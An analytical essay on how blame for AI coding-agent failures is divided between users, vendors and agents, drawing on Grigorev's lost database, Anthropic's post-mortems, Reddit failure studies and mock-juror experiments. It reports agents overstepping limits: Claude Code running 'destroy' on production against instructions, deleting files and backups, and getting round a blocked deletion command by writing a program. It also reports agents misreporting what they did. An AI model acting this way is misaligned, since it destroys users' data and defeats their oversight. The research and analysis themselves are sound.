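Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In late February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the database, servers and network behind its course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev writes, "This incident was my fault".

Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything listed there. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. When Claude ran Terraform on the new laptop, Terraform found no record of the existing system and started building a duplicate. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. In Rootly's interview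 *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he also told Claude explicitly that this was production, that Claude must not touch it, and that Claude should show him the list first.

Grigorev then copied over an archive containing the old state file and pointed Claude to it, so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform. Some duplicates were awkward to delete individually, so Claude said it would use "destroy" instead. This sounded sensible to Grigorev, who hadn't noticed the swap. The command deleted the platform, including the database and its automated backups, but Amazon had kept a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

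Grigorev admits several mistakes. Claude had advised him to keep a new project separate from the course platform, but he refused in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He ran Claude in a mode that skips permission checks, and he saw the "destroy" command and let it run. He had also never fully tested whether he could restore his backups. These failures of permissions, supervision and preparation each made the loss more likely or worse. None concerns the wording of his prompt, which by his account included the prohibition a critic would have asked for.

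Claude also made mistakes. It replaced the record and then ran a command whose effect depended entirely on that record, evidently without checking what was in it. Grigorev told Rootly that he didn't blame Claude, but also that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production record into that folder and then run "destroy", because he knows exactly what the command does. Claude therefore fails the substitution test. In Claude's defence, Grigorev had given it the archive before making sure the clean-up was finished.

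Retellings oversimplified Grigorev's part. According to Rootly's summary of the interview, he approved the command, but in his own article he wrote that Claude announced it and he didn't stop it. Fortune (2026) identified the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing record did start the trouble, but the real platform kept running until Claude restored the record and used it.

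Yue and Grigorev don't quite fit Hebert's pattern, because they criticised how they had trusted and supervised the agent rather than how they had worded the request. Their cases do show how completely a user's confession can draw attention away from what the tool did. Both are experts, and Grigorev said the episode was embarrassing because he teaches Terraform. Experts may find "I was careless" easier to accept than "I couldn't have known", because it leaves them in control of the next attempt. The airline captain Dekker quoted took responsibility in a similar spirit.

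### "Skill issue"

Andrej Karpathy called his own trouble with agents a "skill issue", a phrase from video games, where players use it to mock someone who complains that a game is too hard. The taunt makes some sense there because games are deliberately difficult and overcoming the difficulty is the fun, but people don't buy agents for the enjoyment of getting them to obey.

The phrase is modest and fairly hopeful when people use it about themselves, since a skill can improve with practice, but it tends to end the discussion when used about someone else. Nobody can disprove it, because after any failure a critic can describe a prompt that might have worked.

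Designers have long argued that when people have trouble using a product, the maker's skill is at issue. The psychologist Donald Norman argued in *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988) that people wrongly blame themselves for trouble with badly designed objects. He described a computer keyboard on which pressing "return" instead of "enter" could lose several minutes of work. People often made this mistake but hadn't reported it, because they blamed themselves, so the designers went on believing that the keyboard was fine.

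The title of the study by Shome and colleagues comes from the same tradition. In "Why Johnny Can't Encrypt" (1999), Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar asked people to send secure email with a well-regarded encryption program. Most failed, and Whitten and Tygar blamed the program's interface. Hebert applies this reasoning to agents. He accepts that users acquire skill in working with them, but calls that skill "an incidental consequence of how badly the tools are designed".

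A better interface wouldn't remove all the difficulty of prompting, because some of it comes from language and from people not knowing exactly what they want. One participant in the Johnny study described the problem as the agent not thinking to ask and the user not thinking to tell it. Still, knowing that an agent picks outdated components, or that only a one-word message will stop it, is a skill users need because of how somebody built the product.

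### Three faults behind the complaints

It is harder to tell whether a bad result came from the prompt or the product than the phrase "skill issue" suggests. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. At first this looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic then published a post-mortem tracing the problems to three faults in its own systems.

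Learn Anthropic's condensed copy of *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults. The first sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests from 5 August and 16% at its worst, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The third affected how Claude picks each next word or part of a word. The model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable one.

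Only the stray characters would have been obvious to users as a product fault. The third fault was especially misleading because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. A user who got a bad answer, rewrote the prompt and got a good one would naturally credit the new wording, though resending the old prompt might have worked just as well. With the first fault, by contrast, once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so a user could keep rewriting the prompt in the same conversation without escaping the fault.

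Anthropic had trouble diagnosing the three faults too. Its benchmarks missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic ran the servers and still needed weeks to diagnose the faults, so an onlooker who has seen only the prompt can't be confident that the prompt was at fault.

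Anthropic's public notices at the time didn't blame anyone's wording. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the faults, and it later said it needed continuous feedback from users as well as its own tests. Users who have concluded they prompt badly are unlikely to give that feedback, just as the people with Norman's keyboard didn't.

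The post-mortem doesn't show that every complaint was justified. Even on the worst day, the first fault affected only 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, and a message sent to the wrong server didn't necessarily get a bad answer. Some people who complained that month had surely written poor prompts. The faults lowered the quality of answers in general, but the post-mortem doesn't connect them to deleted data.

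A second wave of complaints followed in spring 2026. Fortune reports that Anthropic's executives first attributed the problems to deliberate changes, which they said the company had listed in its public record of updates. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company later traced them to three changes in its products. One was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Willison, who often leaves sessions idle for a day or longer, singled out this change. A user who saw Claude behave this way could easily have thought that their instructions weren't emphatic enough.

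### When self-criticism helps

Prompting is still a real skill. People who know that an agent may lose early instructions in a long conversation can repeat the important ones, and people who know that it may mistake the first step for the whole task can describe the whole task. In his guide to coding agents, Willison argues that understanding how they work helps people decide how to use them. *Agentic Programming*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, holds that people remain responsible for what their software does but need different skills to produce it. A user who blames the vendor for everything will probably learn these skills more slowly.

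Self-criticism is also practical because users can act on it immediately. While Grigorev waited for Amazon to restore his database, he turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and created backups that don't depend on the database. He set up a nightly test that restores a copy and checks that it works. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

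But Grigorev's self-criticism was useful because he identified the right faults, and almost none of his changes were to wording. If he had decided that his prompt was too weak, he might have written "do not touch production" in capitals and kept skipping the permission checks. He was sceptical even of firmer rules about particular commands. He told Rootly about a post describing an agent that couldn't run a blocked deletion command, so it wrote a short program to do the same thing. He said that for anything serious, the agent should have no access to production. He didn't go that far for his own small project, where he kept development and production in one Amazon account to save money and effort, and he suspected he was still overconfident about Terraform.

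## Whether better wording would have prevented the failure

After Claude Code destroyed his database, Alexey Grigorev changed almost everything except the wording of his prompts. Many other users start by changing the prompt. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Shravika Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users what they would do after various kinds of failure. Changes to the instructions made up 36% of the long-term remedies they proposed, more than any other type of remedy.

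Better wording makes sense as a remedy if it would have made the failure much less likely. People who blame the user generally assume that it would have, but researchers have tested this. Some instructions help a good deal, though often not the ones a user thinks of after an accident.

### What Reddit users complained about

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They used a language model to help find posts in which an agent had mishandled work that a user had entrusted to it, leaving out complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough. They found 4,367 such posts describing 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories.

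In 13.0% of the failures, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in another 11.5% it departed from the course the user expected, such as a plan the user had approved. Together, these were about twice as common as the failures that best fit a gap in the prompt, in which the agent did extra work nobody had requested (7.5%) or took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking (4.2%). Clearer wording seems unlikely to help when an agent breaks an explicit instruction. However, some of those instructions were surely vague or contradictory, and some users may never have stated the course they expected.

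These percentages are shares of complaints, so the 13.0% doesn't mean that agents break 13 of every hundred instructions. To calculate that rate, someone would have to count all the instructions agents received, including the ones they followed, which people rarely post about. An experiment can produce a rate because the researchers choose the tasks. In *SNARE* (2026), coding agents took unauthorised extra actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks. But the researchers designed those tasks to provoke such actions, so 19.51% isn't the rate in ordinary use either.

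The Reddit shares don't show which failures users meet most often. Mittal and colleagues gave each of the 73 users short scenarios illustrating five categories and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. The ranking of categories by how often users had experienced them had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter or apologise too much, 13 had experienced this, yet no participant had mentioned it when asked earlier to recall a failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the survey's ranking is rough.

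Mittal and colleagues count broken instructions, abandoned plans, poor planning and failure to adapt as adherence failures. These fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of reported failures over the 18 months. One explanation they offer is that models became better at following instructions and people gave them bigger jobs. That is plausible, but complaints about agents that ran on without progress or used too many resources also grew, which could have lowered the share of adherence failures by itself.

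The 73 users also rated how serious each type of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally thought the most serious failures were the hardest to spot, and the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the categories. These failures included not asking before a consequential step and getting round a security control. Someone who adds a line to the prompt after each failure can respond only to the failures they notice, which may well be the milder ones. The agent's own report may not help, since 10.3% of the failures on Reddit consisted of agents misreporting what they had done. Users seemed partly aware of the problem, as they tended to propose tighter permissions when an agent had exceeded its authority.

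### A sentence about scope

Careful wording worked in one experiment. For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 76 small tasks, identical except that one included a "Scope of consent" block spelling out what the agent was allowed to do. In one task, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder containing junk, project files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Without the block, Claude Code deleted every file.

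Claude Code overstepped in 0% to 3.9% of the tasks with the block and 15.8% to 21.1% without it, depending on which of three models it was running. A critic could fairly tell a user who lost their credentials in this way that a few more words would probably have helped.

It is less clear how far this extends to other tasks. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 tasks by hand and treat the result as an upper limit. When they varied the style of the prompt, the clutter in the folder and other features all at once, the benefit for one model shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Results on the hand-picked tasks also varied between runs. With another model and no block, Claude Code overstepped in 21.1% of them in one run and 6.6% in a repeat with a different random seed. The people who wrote the block also knew where the traps were, whereas a real user has to guess which boundaries will matter.

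The choice of product made more difference than the block did. On a larger set of 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 27.7% of the time inside Claude Code, which Qu and colleagues ran with its permission checks off. Inside OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask whether it should continue, the same model overstepped 1.1% of the time.

Vendors also write part of what the model reads, and their wording can make failures more likely. Users who never see that text can hardly write a prompt to counteract it. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes tasks in which the agent could not carry out the user's instruction without breaking a documented rule. When the software around the model included instructions to persist, every model broke the rule more often. Agents also broke the rule more often with a user who simply delegated (65.3% of the time) than with one who asked questions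 (41.7%). Telling an agent to document its own work made it less likely to break the rule, even with no user present.

A plain prohibition is probably useful, but it isn't dependable. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) covers agents whose memory still contains a withdrawn policy. These agents chose the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials where the prompt had no rule against it, and in 12.9% of trials where the prompt explicitly prohibited it. The two sets of trials involved different actions, some of which models tend to refuse anyway, so the rules don't account for the whole difference.

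Deleting backups stood out: agents did it in 46.1% of trials despite the rule against it. That rule was the only one with an exception, which allowed deletions that the chief information security officer had approved in writing. (PocketOS's rule about git commands also had an exception, for actions the user explicitly requested.) But the withdrawn policy on backups was also the only one written to take precedence, so nobody can tell which of the two features raised the rate.

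### Adding a rule after each failure

After an accident, users often forbid whatever just went wrong. A made-up example shows how little this can achieve. Suppose a task has 20 limits that the user hasn't written down, such as leaving the backups alone and not emailing customers. The agent respects each limit with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that it respects all of them is

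0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about one task in three goes wrong somewhere, even though the agent is 98% reliable on every single limit. The user then writes a rule that guarantees the limit that failed last time. That leaves 19 uncertain limits, and the chance of a clean run becomes

0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.68

The new rule works perfectly, and the user will hardly notice any improvement.

This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any agent, and the result depends on its assumptions. One of its assumptions is that the agent is equally likely to respect each of the 20 limits. In practice, the agent is probably less likely to respect a limit it has just broken. If it had respected that limit only 80% of the time, a sentence that guaranteed compliance would be well worth adding to the prompt, because it would raise the chance of a run with no violations from about 54% to 68%.

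Another assumption is that adding the new rule doesn't make the agent less reliable on the other 19 limits. If the longer prompt lowered the agent's reliability on each of them from 98% to 97.8%, the chance of a clean run would fall to about 66%, slightly lower than before the user wrote the rule.

The assumption of independence has some support. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten simple instructions at once, such as including a keyword or using bullet points. By multiplying the success rates for the individual instructions, they could predict how often a model followed all ten, with an average error of about two percentage points. But this worked only if they measured each rate with the other nine instructions present. When they used rates from prompts with a single instruction, the predictions were off by 34 points on average, because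 models follow an instruction less reliably when the prompt contains others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code under a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this effect. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one, but when a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o followed each of them 85.0% of the time on average. The researchers then used a program to search for the best subset of requirements to include. It dropped about half of them, and the shorter prompts improved overall compliance by 3.8%. Most of these models date from 2024, and the rules concerned style and content, so current agents may handle long lists much better. But Anthropic still recommends keeping rule files short, so adding a rule probably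 still reduces compliance with the others.

A rule helps more if it covers many limits at once. In the made-up example, if telling the agent to ask before any irreversible step cut its failure rate on each of the 20 limits from 2% to 1%, the chance of a run with no failures would rise from 67% to 82%. The size of that cut is a guess, but the example shows why a general statement of scope, like the block that Qu and colleagues tested, can do more than a ban on one command.

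### Requirements the user didn't know about

Leaving things out of a prompt is normal and often harmless. Yang and colleagues tested 60 requirements that a developer might want for tasks such as giving travel advice. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did so most often for formatting requirements (70.7% of cases) and much less often for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. Stating a requirement raised compliance by 22.6 percentage points on average.

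But users can only state what they know. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, built 64 software and research tasks around users who understand only part of their problem. In one, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request is sensible, but the logs show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice.

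Each task had five requirements, and the user's first instruction covered at most two. The agent could discover the others from the code, the records or its own experiments. When the instruction listed all five requirements, eight leading models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks. With the partial instruction, their success on the first attempt was 53 to 67 percentage points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, dropped from 64.1% to 10.9%.

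People who fault the wording can point to that gap, and a complete instruction would have prevented most of the failures. But the user in these tasks could not have written one. To mention the double charge, the user would have had to study the payment logs first, which was part of the work they were handing over. The gap is also large because Liu and colleagues built it into every task, so its size doesn't show how incomplete everyday prompts are.

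A study of 100 recorded coding sessions found that the first instruction in 56 of them omitted something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have worked out 52% from the project. The rest presumably had to come from the user, so on this evidence the fault is split fairly evenly between users and agents.

One change of wording helped in the 64 tasks, and a vendor could make it once for all its customers instead of leaving it to each user. Liu and colleagues told the models either to carry out the instruction literally or to treat it as evidence of what the project needed. With the second wording, the share of requirements the leading models met on the first attempt rose by 16 to 34 percentage points. Making the agent plan before acting didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models they tried it on, partly because the agents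 stopped investigating too early.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and found that the agents often had the information they needed. In 25 cases, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, it ran a check whose output showed the problem, but never fixed it. In those 21 cases, rewording the user's request probably would not have made the problem clearer than the output did.

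*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) points to a related weakness in Claude Code's plans, which covered 79.7% of the expected information about where to make a change but only 41.6% of the expected information about constraints and how to check the result.

### Letting the agent ask

A user who can't write a complete prompt may still be able to answer the agent's questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from programming tasks and found that agents performed up to 74% better when they could get the missing information from a simulated user.

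*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared asking questions with having a complete brief. Its 100 tasks were based on real software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent started with an incomplete request and could question another model, which played the client and had all the requirements. Once the agent began programming, it got no further help. Two models also did the tasks without asking anything, and again with the full requirements. The table gives the share of tasks in which the finished software passed every test.

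| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The client's opening request was equally incomplete whether or not the agent asked questions, so the large improvement in the middle column didn't come from better wording by the client. The last column supports the critics, because a client who wrote everything down at the start would have got even better results. Even then, the agents failed more than a quarter of the tasks on average, and those failures can't be due to missing requirements.

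Real clients are less helpful than the simulated one, which was always available and whose answers a second model checked for accuracy. Li and colleagues had also instructed the agents to ask about critical details. Without such an instruction, an agent may not detect that information is missing, as happened with the ambiguous requests in *AgentAbstain*.

Developers can train agents to ask for clarification. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Agents using other methods asked about vague instructions about as often, but were worse overall at judging when to ask. Unnecessary questions are a problem because people who receive too many requests stop reading them.

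### A sentence and a cockpit lever

Fitts and Jones could recommend rearranging the controls in a cockpit because each control had a known effect. A working flap lever moves the flaps every time. The same prompt can have different effects, because the software normally chooses the model's words partly at random, and one different choice early on can lead to a different action. But an agent has an advantage over a lever, since it can fill in what the user left out or ask about it.

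An agent's average behaviour over many runs can be quite steady. When Qu and colleagues repeated their 500-task test on one model with three random seeds, the model overstepped in 12.8%, 11.4% and 12.4% of the tasks. But a user typically runs a task once, and can't tell from one good result whether the prompt was well written or the run was lucky.

The effect of small wording changes varies widely. In one scenario in *Read and Ignore* (2026), a Qwen model was free to choose what to do, but in 60% of runs it replied that it needed an instruction. One rewording of the same prompt lowered that figure to 0%, and another raised it to 100%. Each wording had only ten runs, and the models in this work were small or fairly old. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports that a single edit to an instruction could significantly change how often a robot completed its task, though one of its two models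 was less sensitive than the other. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no statistically reliable change in four models' decisions after rewording 262 questions.

Because of this randomness, if a critic reruns a failed task once with better wording and it succeeds, that is only weak evidence that the wording would have prevented the failure. A fair test would run both versions of the prompt many times from the same starting point. That is rarely practical after an accident, especially if the agent has deleted the data needed to recreate the starting point.

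Prompts also give poor feedback. With Chapanis's rubber wheel on the lever, a pilot could feel which control he was holding before he moved it. A user usually learns how an agent understood an instruction from what the agent does next or from its own account, which may be misleading. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes agents working from a summary of an earlier conversation that kept the goal but dropped a prohibition, as apparently happened to Summer Yue. The agents' status messages stayed confident and gave no sign that anything was missing. Given the same faulty summary, one model asked for approval before suspending five accounts, and another suspended them immediately.

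Human-factors researchers use the term "mode error" for losing track of what an automated system is doing. Wang and colleagues point out that these researchers studied it in trained operators whose automation did a fixed job. People who delegate open-ended tasks in ordinary language generally have less training and more to keep track of. Mittal and colleagues suggest a dry run, in which the agent previews the whole job so that the user can correct it before the agent takes any real action. This is probably the remedy closest to the rubber wheel.

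Finally, a vendor can replace the model behind a prompt without the user's knowledge, whereas a lever stays the same until a mechanic changes it. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. When the prompt left a requirement unstated, compliance with it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, nearly twice as often as when the prompt stated it. A small update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

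Important requirements are worth writing down, because a stated rule is more likely to survive an update than a default the user happened to rely on. But users often don't know which defaults they are relying on until one disappears, and then a prompt that worked for months looks careless.

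## How people divide the blame in experiments

Researchers can run an agent many times to study whether a better prompt would have prevented a failure, but how much blame the user deserves is a judgement. Psychologists study such judgements by giving people a vignette, a short invented story, and asking them to rate how much blame each character deserves. They can change one detail, such as what the user asked for, and keep the rest of the story the same.

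### A harmless request and a harmful method

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants. In the first, a typical user told an AI system to generate money, and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated the user and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45.

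Other participants, who read a version in which the user had asked for the hacking, gave the user 87 and the AI 47. The user's wording clearly mattered to people, but much more when it asked for harm than when it merely failed to rule harm out.

Still, 45 is a lot of blame for someone who asked for nothing wrong. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. Participants then gave only 26 to the AI that made the request. People may expect a user to control an AI system in a way that they don't expect an AI system to control a person.

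How much participants blamed the user also depended on who else was in the story. In one version, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests and had the user leave the AI unsupervised. Participants blamed the user less than before, despite the extra lapse, and blamed the AI about as much. In another version, the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. By the same logic, a news story that mentions only a user and an agent may make the user look worse than one that also names the vendor.

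### A slow website and a neighbour's records

An American court can't make an AI system pay damages, because the system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted to know who gets the blame that people would otherwise assign to the system. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to act as mock jurors in civil cases. The jurors first learned a simplified legal test of fault. An action counted as fault only if it showed a lack of reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that sort was foreseeable.

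Each juror judged two of four stories, each involving a $100,000 loss. In the first, a scammer used a fan's fake recording of an influencer's voice to stage a kidnapping. In the second, a man with a kidney condition followed an AI system's diet plan along with a friend's advice to fast. The third was about a leaked novel. The fourth was about lost data and resembles the incidents with coding agents.

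In that story, the owner of an online electronics store persuades his neighbour, who owns a restaurant, to share a server. The store owner manages it and keeps both businesses' data there without clear labels. The server provider emails him twice to recommend its free backups and better labelling, but he adopts neither. The restaurant owner then gives the password to an AI system and asks it to "Fix my restaurant's website; it has been slow all week!" He doesn't mention that the server holds someone else's data.

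The AI system finds that the server is full. Complaints about food deliveries have to be settled within two days, so it assumes that order records more than a week old are useless, and it deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the electronics store, which can't process orders and returns for months. The store owner sues his neighbour and the vendor. (Nguyen and colleagues call the vendor the "deployer", but it also developed the system.)

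The restaurant owner's prompt, like most prompts, doesn't mention deletion, and the words "my restaurant's website" arguably indicated to the AI system whose data it could touch. Nguyen and colleagues gave the jurors one-line facts about each party. The restaurant owner could have mentioned his neighbour's data in the prompt, but he had never promised to look after the server. The vendor could easily have made its system ask before deleting files, but it had no duty to check who owned them. The store owner had promised to manage the server properly and could have backed it up.

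Like PocketOS, the store owner had relied on a server without a safe copy of his data. He had also ignored two warnings about it. Nguyen and colleagues wrote these facts to suggest that he was about half at fault. Excluding the AI system, the jurors assigned him 41% of the fault on average.

### Taking the AI off the list

The experiment had three phases. In the first, jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the vendor, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI system could not bear fault and divided it again among the other three. In the third, they learned some rules about who pays and could revise their figures.

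Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both of their stories, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. Jurors blamed it in 37% of the judgements about the lost data. One juror gave the AI system 65% of the fault because it had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the vendor separately. Another gave it 35%, but noted that it could delete files only if the vendor's settings allowed it. Jurors who thought the AI systems they used had more of a mind were at most slightly more likely to blame the one in the story.

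Where this blame went in the second phase depends on how one measures it. Three jurors who judged the leaked-novel story illustrate this. In that story, an author emails his unpublished novel to an editor friend, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The vendor trains its system on uploads unless users opt out. The system later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the publisher cancels a $100,000 deal. All three jurors first assigned 10% of the blame to the author, 40% to the vendor, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system.

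The absolute measure starts from the idea that a vendor should answer for its product, so that the vendor takes over the whole of the AI system's share. One of the three jurors did exactly this and ended with 10% for the author, 55% for the vendor and 35% for the editor. Any rise in the victim's or the user's share beyond a small tolerance counts as "blame leakage". The total that reaches the two of them is

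leakage = AI system's original share − change in the vendor's share

The proportional measure allows for jurors who simply scale up everyone's share to fill the gap. If the AI system had a share *a*, then a party with a share *s* is expected to end up with

100 × *s* / (100 − *a*)

With *a* = 15, the author's share rises from 10% to about 12%, the vendor's from 40% to 47% and the editor's from 35% to 41%. Another juror chose these figures, reasoning that the people and the company should share the responsibility. That counts as leakage on the absolute measure but not on the proportional one.

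The remaining juror finally assigned 25% of the blame to the author, 30% to the vendor and 45% to the editor. The vendor's share fell by 10 points even though there was more blame to distribute. The absolute leakage is 15 − (−10) = 25 points. The proportional leakage is about 17 points, because the vendor was expected to get 47% and got 30%.

On the absolute measure, blame leaked to the user, the victim or both in 71 of the 97 judgements (73%) in which jurors had blamed the AI system. On the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). That measure excludes two jurors who had given the AI system all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up. On both measures, blame leaked to the user somewhat more often than to the victim.

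The 73% is persuasive only to someone who already thinks the vendor should take all the blame, a view Nguyen and colleagues don't fully commit to. There is a good case for that view, since an employer generally can't escape liability by saying an employee made the decision. But about a quarter of the 97 judgements concerned the kidnapping and diet stories, which Nguyen and colleagues wrote so that the vendor caused none of the harm. A juror who declined to move the blame in those stories was hardly being unfair to the user.

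The 27% is harder to dismiss, because these jurors did more than spread the blame evenly. But some may have changed their minds when they looked again, and 26 judgements are too few to show how common the pattern would be in real juries.

### What the shift costs

Two rules determine how each party's share of the fault affects compensation. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's own share from the compensation. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share. The alternative, joint and several liability, lets the victim collect the full amount owed from any defendant who is partly at fault.

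The juror who ended with 25%, 30% and 45% would let the author recover at most $75,000 of the $100,000, because 25% of the blame is his own. Under proportionate liability, the vendor owes $30,000 of this and the editor $45,000, so the author gets only $30,000 if the editor has no money. Under joint and several liability, he could collect the whole $75,000 from the vendor.

The table gives what the author would receive under the final figures of all three jurors.

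| Author / vendor / editor | Both defendants can pay | Editor can't pay, proportionate liability | Editor can't pay, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

If the editor has no money, the difference between the top and bottom rows costs the author $25,000 under proportionate liability and $15,000 under joint and several liability. Under the joint rule, the author can still recover the money for blame that moved to the editor, but not for blame that moved to himself.

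Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for vendors and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They admit this could burden small companies. It can also be harsh on any rich defendant, because in its pure form a vendor with 1% of the fault might have to pay nearly all the damages.

The proposal would also be risky if jurors invented a little fault for the vendor so that somebody could pay. The third phase tested for this. A third of the jurors learned only rules under which payment changes gradually with fault. The rest learned one rule under which payment changes abruptly at a threshold, such as one that gives nothing to a victim with half the fault or more. An on-screen calculator converted the jurors' fault percentages into dollars as they typed.

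Jurors who had heard of a cliff, a share of fault at which liability changes abruptly, moved across it in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not heard of it. Together, the four rules with cliffs shifted the results by about 4 percentage points in the victim's favour. That is reassuring, but the estimates for single rules were imprecise. For a rule that makes a defendant liable for everything at 51% of the fault, the data are compatible with a shift of up to 15 points.

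The jurors who did cross the threshold rarely mentioned money. One reduced the store owner's share of the blame in the data-loss story from 50% to 49%, which saved his claim. The juror called this a "small adjustment" and gave the same reasons as before.

### Blaming the prompt for a leak

Another juror, judging the case of the leaked novel, first gave the editor 90% of the fault for "improperly prompting the AI system" and the vendor 10% for not realising how many people don't know how to prompt. After learning about the 51% rule, the juror raised the vendor's share to exactly 51%, on the assumption that the vendor had led the editor to believe the data would be safe, though the story contained no such assurance.

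The original verdict is odd too, since the juror noticed that the editor was careless but called it bad prompting. The novel leaked because the editor uploaded it to a system that trained on uploads by default. He could have asked the author first, opted out of the training or written the feedback himself, but it isn't clear that any wording of his request for feedback would have kept the file out of the training data.

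*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) reports the same complaint from interviews with 28 people who were not AI experts. Banks showed them seven made-up conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly. In one it recommended a hotel inside a volcano to someone planning a holiday in Hawaii, and in another it locked a worker out of everything on the computer except work. Many interviewees put at least part of the blame on people. Some, including interviewees who didn't use chatbots or knew little about them, blamed the programmers. But the more experienced users often said the person in the conversation had prompted badly. One said the user "did not give clear parameters on what exactly she was looking for".

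Banks doesn't count how many people said this and quotes only one. The interviewees were volunteers, a single researcher interpreted what they said, and their stories involved chatbots rather than agents that delete files. The pattern is still plausible, and it fits Hebert's theory that people underestimate how much they adapt to their tools. If it holds, Johnston's substitution test will give harsher results when the imagined peers are experienced users, even if the person who wrote the prompt was a beginner.

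### Drivers who were supposed to be watching

The complaint about supervision has a longer history in research on partly automated cars. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues gave 786 Americans stories about a car with two drivers, one in control and the other ready to intervene. Each driver could be a person or a machine. The car killed a pedestrian in every story. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score out of 100.

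When a machine was driving under human supervision and neither swerved, people gave the machine an average blame rating of 57 and the human 73. When a second machine supervised instead, the driving machine averaged 68 for the same failure. People apparently blamed the machine less because a human had also failed, even though they considered the machine and the human equally competent.

When only the machine was at fault, people blamed it almost as much as they blamed a human in the same position. When one driver kept safely to the lane and the other took control and hit the pedestrian, the one who intervened scored 84 if it was a machine and 87 if it was human.

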